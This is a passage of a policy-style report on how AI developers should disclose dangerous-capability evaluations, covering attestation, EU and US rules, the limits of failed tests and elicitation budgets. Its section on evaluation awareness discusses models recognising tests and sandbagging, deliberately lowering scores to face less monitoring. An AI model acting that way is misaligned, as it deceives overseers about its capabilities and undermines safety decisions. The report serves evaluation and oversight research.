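- **The attester and its ties to the developer.** The EU's code of practice for AI developers defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company, and free from its control in reaching conclusions.
- **The withheld items.** The attester should list what it saw in general terms, and what it asked for but didn't receive.
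- **The checks.** Reading a summary, reading the transcripts and rerunning the test provide very different levels of support.
- **The conclusion.** The attester should state whether the withheld material supports the developer's published claim, and give any reservations.
- **Control over the wording.** Readers should know whether the developer could edit the statement or block an unfavourable one.

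Suppose the developer of a model M publishes only one question from its cell-culture test and withholds the prompts. An institute could report that it read all 80 questions over ten working days, judged nine irrelevant to the threat model, and found that M scored 58% with better prompts, compared with the developer's 52%. Readers would learn that the developer had probably underestimated M, and the institute would not have to reveal any questions or prompts. A statement that the institute "reviewed the test and found it rigorous" would add almost nothing.

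### What the attester must see

An attester can vouch only for what it has examined. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful guide to what an attester needs for that examination. It was written for outsiders who run their own tests, but its distinctions between access to the model, information about it, and time also suit someone checking a developer's tests.

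At the lowest level of access to internal tests, an outside reviewer gets only the developer's assertions, such as a yes or no on whether any internal results conflicted. The next level adds the methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals. The highest level adds full internal reports and transcripts, which can show whether a model failed because it lacked the ability or because the test was badly run. A reviewer who vouches for a test the public can't see needs the highest level, since no other outsider will be able to catch the reviewer's mistakes.

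To rerun the test, the attester also needs access to the model. The basic level of access that Charnock and colleagues describe lets outsiders query versions without refusal training, read the model's reasoning and switch off safety filters. A stronger level lets them train the model further on their own data (fine-tuning), which can bring out abilities that prompting misses. Charnock and colleagues think companies could already offer the stronger level without significant security risks.

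The EU code treats 20 business days as enough for most outside evaluations. Charnock and colleagues note that the testing organisation Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. An attester who only reads existing transcripts may need less time than one who designs new tests, but a week leaves little room to rerun a test that went wrong.

They also describe how OpenAI assured METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal results. This reverses STREAM's arrangement, because OpenAI vouched for its own unpublished evidence. The assurance may have helped METR interpret its findings, but it gave the public no independent check.

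Sharing secrets with an attester creates another place they can leak from. Charnock and colleagues suggest confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms, all of which other industries already use. A confidentiality agreement must still let the attester publish its disagreement, or readers will see only favourable statements.

### Who receives the results by law

European rules already divide readers in this way. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers the most advanced general-purpose AI models. Joining is voluntary, but according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will presume that companies which follow it comply with the EU AI Act. The Commission's enforcement powers, which include requesting information and recalling models, begin on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's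 *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Companies that sign the code must send a model report to the EU AI Office by the time they put a model on the market. They can redact it only where national security law requires. The Office can allow a delay of up to 15 business days if it thinks a company is acting in good faith, but the company must first supply an interim report that justifies its decision to proceed.

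The full report must contain all evaluation results relevant to the model's systemic risks. The company must explain how it ran and scored each test, how it elicited the model's abilities and, where applicable, how the scores compare with human baselines. It must also give the conditions under which its safety case would no longer hold, much as STREAM calls for developers to state what evidence would have changed their conclusion. The code requires at least five random input-output pairs from each relevant evaluation, and the Office can ask for more, whereas STREAM requires only one example, which the developer can choose.

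The public gets much less information than the AI Office. The *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the code's safety text, requires companies to publish a summarised report if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary needs only a high-level description of the results, and companies can remove material to protect safeguards or sensitive commercial information. The code doesn't require the AI Office to publish a view on the parts that only it has seen, so Europe has confidential disclosure without a public attestation.

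California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires the largest developers, when they release a new model, to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. They can redact the summaries to protect trade secrets or public safety, among other reasons, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also provides for public summaries.

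### Which missing details would change a reader's mind

Both sides agree that some details are too dangerous to publish and that readers need some details to judge a test, but they disagree about how much the two sets overlap. The name of a pathogen or the text of a successful jailbreak could help an attacker, but usually wouldn't change a reader's view of the score. The experts' average score, the number of refusals or the score that would have caused concern could easily change that view, and would be almost useless to an attacker. Tiered access does little damage if developers withhold only the first kind of detail from the public.

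Elicitation methods and question content are harder cases. A list of prompting techniques might show that testers barely tried, but it might also help someone get more from the model. The full question set might show that a test missed the hardest part of making a weapon, which would also show an attacker which part that is. An attestation is most valuable for details like these.

An experiment could measure how much withholding details affects readers' judgment. Researchers could give one group of biosecurity experts the public version of several reports and another group the full version, then ask both whether each model had crossed its threshold. If their answers rarely differed, readers would lose little under the Forum's tiers. A separate panel could judge whether the withheld passages would give an attacker anything not already in the published literature. The AI Office is well placed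 to run such a comparison because it should have both versions. Developers could also apply the Forum's 12-month period to whole evaluations and publish the withheld parts once they were out of date, so that anyone could check whether those parts would have changed the conclusion.

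## The case that tests can show a danger but seldom its absence

Sceptics of dangerous capability evaluations argue that even if a developer publishes every detail of a test, the test may have missed something the model can do. When a model completes a task, testers know it can do at least that much, but when it fails, they know only that it failed under those conditions. Sceptics therefore think a developer's first duty in a model report is to state the assumptions under which a low score means safety.

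Companies have long relied on low scores as evidence of safety. In Transformer's January 2025 article *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, Lawrence Chan of METR describes their implicit argument that a model that does badly on a biology quiz could hardly help anyone make a bioweapon. Another researcher, Buck Shlegeris, predicted in the same article that such arguments from inability would fail within a year. He was roughly right about some tests. Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that models had largely saturated its automated biology benchmarks for help to state weapons programmes. But developers still argue from inability where they can. For example, Anthropic's card for Opus 5 describes the model without safeguards as "well below the capability needed" to run an influence operation on its own.

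In *Declare and Justify*, Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute explain that a developer that treats a model as safe because it failed simpler stand-in tasks is assuming that the testers thought of every relevant route to harm, that a model that fails the simpler tasks couldn't do the real ones, and that the testers got the model's best performance. If the developer can't justify those assumptions, Barnett and Thiergart think nobody should draw conclusions beyond the specific tests.

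### Better tools may raise the score later

The Opus 4.6 card has an example of how much a score can depend on tools. Anthropic had the model speed up a piece of computing code, and estimated that a 200-fold speedup represents about 8 hours of skilled human work and a 300-fold speedup about 40 hours. With the company's standard software around the model, the best result was 190-fold, just under the 8-hour mark. With an experimental version it was 427-fold, well past the 40-hour mark. Anthropic took this as a sign that current tools were holding back some of the model's ability, and said it was in a "gray zone" on its threshold for automating AI research.

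Anthropic learned this only because it tried a second set-up, and it had no way to know what a third would have achieved. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart argue that there is no principled way to tell whether testers have reached a model's best performance. Further training or better tools can turn a failure into a success. A model that can almost do each part of a task might also learn what it lacks during a conversation, from material a user supplies.

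Barnett and Thiergart accept an easier standard for misuse. Testers don't have to find the model's true limit, as long as they get more out of it than an attacker could. Testers can have an advantage because they can use a model without safeguards and train it further, while the public gets only a monitored service. That advantage disappears if the developer publishes the model's weights or somebody steals them. It is also smaller against a state with money and specialists than against amateurs, so a developer can more easily justify claiming that its model can't help a novice than that it can't help a government. If the worry is a model acting on its own, there is no attacker to outdo, and Barnett and Thiergart don't see how testers could show that they had reached the model's limit.

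### The tests may miss the real route to harm

A model's failure on a test is reassuring only if the harm requires the skill that the test measures. The STREAM template, for example, includes an invented test on failed cell cultures. A low score suggests that the model can't coach a beginner through that problem, but if one of the attackers already knew how to solve it, the model might still help them with everything else.

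Scores also predict performance on similar test questions better than they predict performance in real attacks. A model that correctly answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions will probably answer about 60% of other questions of the same kind, but attackers don't pick their tasks from a question set. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research says it is very difficult to learn much about anything outside the tested settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, adds that results become less accurate as testers move from single models to groups of agents, because more sources of variation affect them.

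Testers also can't cover a route that nobody has thought of. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a language model trained partly on genomic data, which might notice biological threats that human experts miss. This should matter less for misuse, since testers need to cover only the routes that attackers could find. But attackers can also ask the model for ideas, so a model that is good at finding new routes is harder to test.

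Developers sometimes also treat a current model's failure on a test as evidence about future models, because they expect milder abilities to appear first and serve as a warning. Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions behind such forecasts, including that the gap between the warning and the danger is long enough for somebody to notice. They doubt that anyone can currently justify this assumption, because one improvement in training or elicitation could bring the milder and the dangerous abilities at once. For misuse, developers can partly address this by testing the finished model thoroughly and holding it back if necessary.

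### The model may recognise the test

Some models can detect when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Deliberately underperforming on a capability test is called sandbagging. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that OpenAI, Apollo and Anthropic have all shown that leading models can tell tests from real use with high reliability.

Recognising a capability test distorts the result only if the model also holds back. Recognition is a direct problem for tests of behaviour, where a model may act better because it detects a test. Séb Krier of Google DeepMind, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thinks models recognise tests because artificial set-ups share obvious features, and he isn't alarmed by it.

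In its latest Risk Report, Anthropic treats this as a real possibility. The report came out on 14 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. They could also lower their scores because a person told them to or by their own choice, for example to face less monitoring. Anthropic therefore wants to base some of its arguments on evidence other than realistic tests, such as monitoring of models in use.

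Direct evidence of sandbagging on dangerous capability tests is still thin. Anthropic published a useful account of its checks on Opus 4.6 in less than two pages. It reviewed a sample of test transcripts and found no explicit case. It also looked for tasks on which scores had dropped during training, and found eight out of about 200. It could explain six, but had no clear explanation for the other two, both CBRN tasks, though it thought the cause was probably harmless. It conceded that subtle, unstated sandbagging "could easily go undetected".

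Mowshowitz suggests comparing a model's dangerous skills with related harmless ones, since a model that held back only on the dangerous tests would show a mismatch. Opus 4.6 scored 60% on a test of creative but harmless biology, up from 52% for its predecessor, while its results on the dangerous tests barely changed. He found that suspicious, though saturation could also explain some of the mismatch. If developers published both sets of scores side by side, readers could look for such mismatches themselves.

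### How much a failed test should reassure anyone

The sceptics' argument becomes clearer with numbers. Suppose that before testing, a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has some dangerous capability. A model without the capability fails the test 90% of the time. A capable model fails only 5% of the time, because the testers are good at getting its best performance. If C means that the model is capable and F that it fails, Bayes' rule gives

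P(C | F) = (0.20 × 0.05) / (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.90) = 0.01 / 0.73 ≈ 1.4%

Among 1,000 such models, 10 of the 200 capable ones would fail the test, as would 720 of the 800 others. Only 10 of the 730 failing models would be dangerous.

Now suppose the testers used poor prompts and tools, so that a capable model fails 40% of the time. Then 80 capable models fail along with the 720 others, and a failing model has an 80 in 800, or 10%, chance of being capable. The score in the model report would look the same in both cases.

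| Quality of the test | Capable models that fail | Chance of capability after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Strong elicitation | 5% | 1.4% |
| Strong elicitation, but one capable model in ten always underperforms on purpose | 14.5% | 3.9% |
| Weak elicitation | 40% | 10% |
| Test unrelated to the danger | 90% | 20% |

In the last row the failure tells the reader nothing, because capable and incapable models fail equally often.

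The starting estimate matters as well. If the reader begins with a 50% probability that the model has the capability, which may be reasonable for a model that is much better than its predecessors at everything else, the model's failure on the test lowers that to 5.3% with strong elicitation and about 31% with weak elicitation. The same test result is therefore less reassuring with each generation of models.

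Running more tests helps only if they have different weaknesses. With weak elicitation, if a model failed two independent tests, the 10% would fall to about 4.7%. If the same poor prompts cause both failures, the second adds no evidence. A report with ten low scores may therefore contain little more evidence than a report with one.

Neither readers nor developers can directly measure how often capable models fail tests. A developer could get a rough estimate by rerunning old tests on old models with today's tools and counting how many failures become successes. The estimate would probably be too low, since it leaves out tools not yet invented, but it would be better than a guess.

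### Easy tests and the burden of proof

The best reply to the sceptics is a rule-out test, in which testers choose a task much easier than the dangerous one. If a model can't find a simple mistake in a laboratory protocol, better prompts probably won't enable it to guide a beginner through months of laboratory work.

Suppose a capable model fails an easy test only 1% of the time, and an incapable one fails it 30% of the time. If the chance that the model is capable is again 20% before the test, a failure reduces it to 0.8%, which is lower than in any row of the table. But 70% of incapable models pass, and a pass raises the chance only to about 26%. Easy tests can therefore give evaluators strong reassurance about weak models, but evaluators learn almost nothing from them about strong ones.

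That is roughly what happened with Opus 4.6. It had saturated most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research ability, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes. The survey asked whether the model could, with better tools, replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five people at first said this was likely or already possible. Anthropic contacted all five, and each either had had an easier or different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection, so Anthropic reported 0 out of 16. Mowshowitz objects that the survey asked whether replacement was more than 50% likely. The result would also have been zero if all 16 people had thought it 40% likely.

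A second reply concerns the standard of proof. If no test result could ever count as evidence against a danger, every model report would have to conclude that nobody can exclude it. A small language model from 2019 would get the same verdict as the most capable model of 2026, so the verdict would not help readers tell them apart.

Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* makes a related objection, mainly about models that pursue goals of their own. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe. Redwood Research expects bad safety cases, because researchers who have to write one start looking for reasons to believe the conclusion, and the company probably wouldn't stop if they found none. It would prefer a report that collects the strongest evidence for and against risk and identifies where the evidence is too weak to rule out a risk.

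It also gives the case against its own proposal. Developers can hide evidence of danger or avoid looking for it, and if critics have to prove the danger, that missing evidence sounds like permission to continue rather than the reason to pause it would be if developers had to prove safety. Redwood Research agrees that the burden should be on developers, but it doubts that "this company can't demonstrate safety" would be compelling enough to trigger strong action. Better tests wouldn't settle that doubt, because it is a prediction about politics.

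### Declaring assumptions and publishing evidence

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to require a published list of assumptions, with a justification for each and a review by outside experts. They would allow exceptions where publication might alert attackers to a new route. Suppose an older model scored 20% on the invented cell-culture test, under the 35% that the developer had set as ruling the ability out. Its list might look like this:

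| Assumption | What it means for this test | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The testers considered the likely routes to harm | Beginners would have to grow the virus themselves | Outside biosecurity experts looked for an easier route and found none |
| The real task requires the tested skill | A beginner who can't fix a failed culture can't finish | In an uplift trial, beginners without this help got stuck |
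| The testers got more from the model than attackers could | Attackers have neither the weights nor better tools | Several set-ups and further training gave similar scores |
| The model did not hold back | Its true ability is also low | It scored equally badly on harmless questions about cell culture |

STREAM covers parts of this list, since full credit requires developers to justify the test's relevance and describe elicitation. A developer could still do both without connecting them to its conclusion. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) makes a similar point about AI regulation in general. It proposes a "Validity Case", in which assessors ask which assumptions exclude other interpretations of a measurement. It warns that completing a documentation checklist can't replace this analysis.

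Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, thinks companies' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that outside investigators should therefore publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can form their own views without relying on the investigators' judgement. She is writing about humans losing control of AI, where the science is younger than in biosecurity, but much of her argument applies to capability tests too.

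Like STREAM's supporters, Cotra expects rivals to learn from each other's publications. Legal and social obstacles make it hard for them to share details privately, and current system cards aren't detailed enough for a rival to copy a method. Publishing more detail could also let scientists outside the industry, who gain less from fast progress, help set standards, and let readers judge the evaluators. Readers can't tell from a high-level verdict or a bare attestation whether an investigation was careful or friendly. Cotra accepts that there are limits to what can be published. METR's own Hugging Face report described its methods but left out its prompts and code.

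In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo, assess its internal models and safeguards. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will publish its methods and limitations, including the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask for redactions, but Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI can also withhold information and choose which staff Apollo speaks to. Given these restrictions, the list of questions Apollo could not assess may be the most useful part of its reports, because it will show readers where Apollo found nothing because it could not look.

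### Where the sceptics are right and where they overreach

The sceptical argument is strongest when a model is close to a threshold, when its weights are public, or when the feared attacker is a state. In each case, a capable model has a fair chance of failing the developer's tests and succeeding later when someone else uses it. The argument is also strong for models that might act against their developers, because they may have a reason to fail the tests on purpose.

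The argument is weaker when applied to the claim that an ordinary model can't help a novice with a difficult laboratory project. Barnett and Thiergart write that tests "do not provide strong evidence about the lack of capabilities". But in the worked example with strong elicitation, an incapable model is 18 times as likely to fail as a capable one (90% against 5%), and most people would call that strong evidence. It isn't proof, but few safety decisions in any field rest on proof. Their concession about misuse also supports this, although they consider it extremely likely that the tests of 2024 missed important routes or failed to bring out models' full capabilities.

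They are also too confident about what a success shows. As Righetti noted, a model that passes a stand-in task might still be useless to a novice, so a claim that danger is present needs assumptions too.

For high-risk systems, they would stop development unless the assumptions hold with very high probability, and they say developers can't currently justify many of those assumptions. Someone who thinks the possible harm is extreme may accept such a severe remedy. A less drastic rule would make the required evidence depend on the size of the harm and whether it is reversible, as the proposal for a Validity Case suggests.

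Evidence from outside the tests can also narrow the gap. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claims about sabotage by Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. METR said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. A model report published on release day can't include this kind of evidence, so a developer that relies on low scores should update its report once the model has been in use for a while.

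## What a report must say about elicitation

Because a model's score depends on elicitation, readers need to know the testers' methods and budget.

A language model works through a task by producing tokens, which are small pieces of text, and each token takes computing time. Testers usually cap the tokens, turns, minutes or dollars a model can use, and a model that reaches the cap fails even if it was close to a solution. Tools such as web search or a command line let the model look things up and check its work. Scaffolding, the software that passes a model its instructions and the results of its actions, can help it stay on task over many steps. Fine-tuning can make a model better at a particular kind of task.

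Testers can spend extra computing power on one long attempt or on several separate ones. If a model solves a task in 20% of independent attempts, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. That figure matters in a real attack only if the attacker can recognise the successful attempt. Someone breaking into a computer can see whether an attempt worked, but a beginner with five different laboratory protocols may not know which one is right. A developer that reports a best-of-five score should therefore explain how it picked the best answer.

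### Which version, with which safeguards

The three criteria in STREAM's third group cover elicitation. Criterion 3.i requires a developer to identify each version it tested and state whether it was identical to the released model and whether it had the full set of safeguards. If the developer tested only other versions, full credit requires an estimate of how their ability differs from the released model's. McCaslin and colleagues accept any reasonable method, since no established one exists. For example, the developer could run both versions on a benchmark that isn't saturated, or describe how much longer one was trained. Earlier versions are often weaker, so without this estimate readers may think the released model is less capable than it is.

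A model can do worse with its safeguards off, as OpenAI's o1 did on two chemical and biological tests. Further training to remove a model's refusals can apparently damage its other abilities, which is a good reason to test both versions.

Criterion 3.ii covers the safeguards active during each test and any attempt to get past them. For full credit, the developer must indicate how thorough those attempts were, for example in staff hours, or explain why it made none. Where refusals affected the result, it should also disclose how many questions the model refused, so that readers can work out how much the refusals could have lowered the score. A model that gets 26 of 50 questions right and refuses 8 scores 52%, but it might have scored up to 68% if it had answered everything.

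Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, go further and want every developer to report results both with and without safeguards. A test without safeguards estimates the harm that could follow if the safeguards fail or somebody steals the model. A test with them shows how often the released product helps with dangerous requests. The two results together lead to different decisions:

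| Dangerous ability without safeguards | Refusals with safeguards | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| No | Strong | Release is probably safe, perhaps even with public weights |
| No | Weak | Release may be safe, but the safeguards need work before a stronger model arrives |
| Yes | Strong | A restricted service may be safe if the weights are secure |
| Yes | Weak | The developer needs stronger safeguards before any release |

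They illustrated this with four leading models of 2024. They had no versions with safeguards off, so they estimated underlying ability from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, which the models almost never refused. They then measured how often each model helped with 39 requests that were more openly dangerous. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70% to 75% of the chemistry questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10% to 15%. Someone who saw only the ability scores would have treated the two models alike.

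The experiment was small and used plain requests rather than determined attempts at misuse, so it shows why both results are useful but not how safe any of those models was. Bowen and colleagues' survey of published reports is more informative. Among the leading developers, only OpenAI, in its o1 system card, gave detailed results both with and without safeguards. Google reported results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its models but didn't specify how often that version still refused. Bowen and colleagues want a common definition of a safeguards-off model, requiring at least that it comply with every request it is able to fulfil.

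One objection is that a developer needs only one good argument for safety, either that the model can't do the dangerous task or that it reliably refuses to. Bowen and colleagues reply that developers also need the results to plan for later models. That reply works well for ability tests, because safeguards can fail, but less well for refusal tests on a harmless model, which mostly show how prepared the developer is for its next one. Bowen and colleagues also accept that a safeguards-off version creates its own security risk, which developers would have to manage with strict access controls.

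Their minimum for public disclosure is lower than STREAM's. It would let a developer publish only whether the model had crossed each threshold and give the scores and methods to a government institute. Readers could not then check whether weak elicitation explained a reassuring result.

### Prompts, tools, limits and staff time

For half credit under criterion 3.iii, the developer must list its methods for prompting the model and sampling answers, along with any tools, scaffolding or fine-tuning. For full credit, it must describe these in detail, including how it designed the prompts, what data it used for fine-tuning, the limits on time and tokens, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are.

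McCaslin and colleagues cite an argument by Adler (2025) that reporting "custom fine-tuning" is much less informative than specifying the data and methods. The developer might have trained the model only to stop refusing, or might also have trained it on specialist biology data, which could make it more skilled. A reader who knows only that the model was fine-tuned can't tell whether the test approximated an attacker who had got past the safeguards or one who had also improved the model.

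STREAM's example answer describes six researchers working for eight weeks, plus 120 hours from outside red-teamers and 40 hours of expert consultation. Although 3.iii doesn't strictly require staff hours, developers should include them, because hours are one of the few measures that let a reader compare the testers' effort with an attacker's.

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), summarises a checklist that AISI wrote for its own teams. The checklist includes a baseline to compare against, a pilot study and a record of techniques that didn't help. Model reports rarely need the whole record, but a list of failed techniques would stop critics from suggesting things the developer had already tried.

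METR (2024) had earlier recommended that a score reflect the abilities people could probably bring out with a plausible amount of further work on the model, since a user or thief might do that work after release. It also recommended that testers develop their methods on a separate set of tasks before running the real test, with a suitable token budget for each task.

Tuning and scoring need separate tasks because testers who adjust their prompts until a model does well on particular questions will get an inflated score on them. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies that includes AISI, published *Best Practice*, which calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it recommends using two to five questions for exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning and 20% to 30%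 for the final score. Evaluators should also record every setting they tried and why they chose the final one.

That split is hard to apply to a small private test. A developer with 33 questions would have only seven to ten left for the final score, too few for a precise result. It could tune on a similar public benchmark instead, or report that it tuned on the test questions and that the score may be too high. In STREAM's example, an invented developer tries its methods on a representative subset of the questions but doesn't state whether it excluded that subset from the final score.

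Tests can also fail for mundane reasons. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 test transcripts that found quality problems such as refusals and faulty use of tools. A list of elicitation techniques wouldn't reveal these problems, so it would help if developers also reported how many transcripts they read and how many failures they traced to the test set-up.

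### Results under other conditions

Criterion 4.iii asks whether the developer also ran the test under conditions that differ in some major way relevant to safety, such as with different tools or safeguards. Half credit requires the results or a statement that the developer ran no such tests. Full credit requires clear summary statistics, or an explanation of why there are none. STREAM's invented example shows why a second set of results is valuable:

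| Set-up | Limits | How the score is calculated | Mean score (95% confidence interval) | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8,000 tokens, 45 seconds | Mean of 5 runs | 47.3% (42.1–52.5) | 68.8% |
| Extra scaffolding | Same | Mean of 5 runs | 52.6% (47.9–57.3) | 71.2% |
| Extra scaffolding | Extended | Best of 5 | 63.7% (58.9–68.5) | 81.9% |

The confidence interval in the first row covers only random variation within one set-up. It doesn't cover what the model could do with better software or more time, and the 63.7% in the last row lies well outside it. Someone who saw only the first row would think the model gets about half the questions right and is unlikely to do much better than 52.5%. If experts averaged 62%, as in another of STREAM's invented examples, the model would be clearly behind them in the first row and level with them in the last. The reader would also miss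 how easily the score rose, and that ease suggests outsiders could raise it further after release.

The last row changes both the limits and the scoring, so readers can't tell which produced most of the 11.1-point gain over the second row. If the developer used the answer key to pick the best of five answers, as STREAM's example of elicitation suggests, it also gave the model help that an attacker wouldn't have. A fourth row, with extended limits and the mean of five runs, would separate the two effects.

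### How much elicitation adds

For years the standard reference on this was a 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues. According to McCaslin and colleagues, it found that single techniques such as step-by-step prompting or scaffolding could raise a model's scores enough to rival those of significantly larger models. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* explains the unit for such comparisons, the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute would have produced the same improvement. AISI estimates the gain from elicitation at five to twenty times. Such figures are useful for comparing techniques, but a reader can't use them to work out how many points to add to a particular score.

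*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 with much larger token budgets than usual. The methods were deliberately simple. A model replaced its earlier work with a summary when its working memory filled up, and it could submit answers repeatedly. The table compares the models' scores at the largest budget with their scores at the budgets other evaluators typically use for published results.

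| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (work at a computer's command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
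| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the usual budget. McFadyen and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound because methods tailored to each benchmark might do better. Even so, the table shows that no single correction works for every score.

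The measured gain from extra effort also depends on the starting point. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of related work for a wider audience, reports a gain of about 25% on the two computing benchmarks, where McFadyen and colleagues found about one point or less. The summary starts from a budget of 1 million tokens, while the paper starts from the upper end of what other evaluators had used. Developers who report a gain from extra effort should state the baseline.

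In one condition, McFadyen and colleagues also told the models whether each submission was correct. Repeated submissions then added 25.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 9.3 without this feedback. Feedback made no significant difference on three of the other four benchmarks. An experiment in biology may take days to show whether a plan worked, so scores from a test with instant feedback could overstate a model's usefulness to an attacker.

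Newer models have usually made better use of large token budgets than older ones. A token cap that was more than enough for last year's model may therefore be too low for this year's, and a developer that keeps the old cap to keep scores comparable may miss part of the improvement. It can avoid this by reporting both the score at the old cap and the score from its best elicitation effort.

### An evaluator that found its own tests too short

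AISI had used tests capped at 2.5 million tokens per task to estimate how quickly models were improving at cyberattack tasks, and had warned that the cap might understate their ability. It measured progress by the "80% time horizon", the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. When AISI raised the cap to 50 million tokens, the estimated horizon of the most capable models rose from roughly 2 hours to about 14 hours. The trend for models released over the previous year also became about 60% steeper, so AISI had underestimated the pace of improvement as well as the models' ability under the old cap.

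Token caps affected long tasks most, because the number of tokens a model needs grows roughly in line with the time a person would take. AISI's simulated attack on a computer network, The Last Ones, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A report on such a task should therefore give both the token cap and the estimated human time, so that readers can judge whether the model had a realistic chance of finishing.

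AISI concluded that a curve showing the score at each budget describes a capability better than a single number does. It now tests leading models at several budgets and is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", at which the model has stopped solving new tasks. Anthropic had drawn a similar lesson from testing Claude Opus 4.6 with experimental software.

Cost is a weak reason for setting low token limits in this field. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which covers tests run with the security firm Irregular, reports that an attempt at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At the average price, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a test with the lower limit would have missed those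 successes. AISI wants evaluators to disclose their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, which it found they do inconsistently.

### Is a list of methods enough?

The main disagreement is whether a developer need only describe its elicitation methods or must also estimate how much better the model could do with more effort. STREAM's third group of criteria requires the description. McCaslin and colleagues reason that outsiders can't easily verify that testers reached a model's limit, so the developer should give outsiders enough detail to judge for themselves. STREAM's criterion 6.iii does require a forecast of near-term gains, but the forecast can be brief and needn't concern any particular test.

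The case for estimating how much more elicitation would raise a score is that most readers can't work this out from a list of techniques. A list shows whether the testers missed something obvious, but of two models tested with the same techniques, one could have reached its limit while the other was still improving when the tokens ran out. In 2024, METR proposed that developers add a safety margin for later improvements by the company or by malicious users. METR tried to estimate the size of this margin by measuring how far modest extra work raised the scores of agents built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Those models are too old for the results to serve as a margin today.

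Developers can at least estimate the benefit of a larger token budget. McFadyen and colleagues calculate how fast the score is still rising when the model reaches the cap:

g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

y(cap) is the score at the full token budget, and y(cap/2) is the score at half of it. g is the number of points the model would gain from a tenfold larger budget if its score kept rising at the same rate per doubling. If a model scores 40% at 5 million tokens and 43% at 10 million, g is 3 / 0.301, or about 10 points. McFadyen and colleagues count anything under 1 point as weak remaining growth. By that measure, all ten models they examined were still improving on AISI's short cyber tasks when they reached the cap.

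This figure takes almost no extra work to produce. If the developer logs how many tokens the model had used when it solved each task, a single set of runs gives the score at every smaller budget. METR (2026) sensibly suggests that a raw score is fine if extra spending barely changes it, but that the measure has to account for spending if it makes a large difference.

The slope has limits. On a test with 100 tasks, the 3-point rise in the example would depend on three tasks. A flat curve may also mean that the scaffolding was poor, or that a limit on turns stopped the model before the token cap did. And the slope measures only the effect of more of the same effort, so it can't predict the effect of fine-tuning or of a tool nobody has built yet. A developer that presented it as the whole remaining gap would give readers false confidence.

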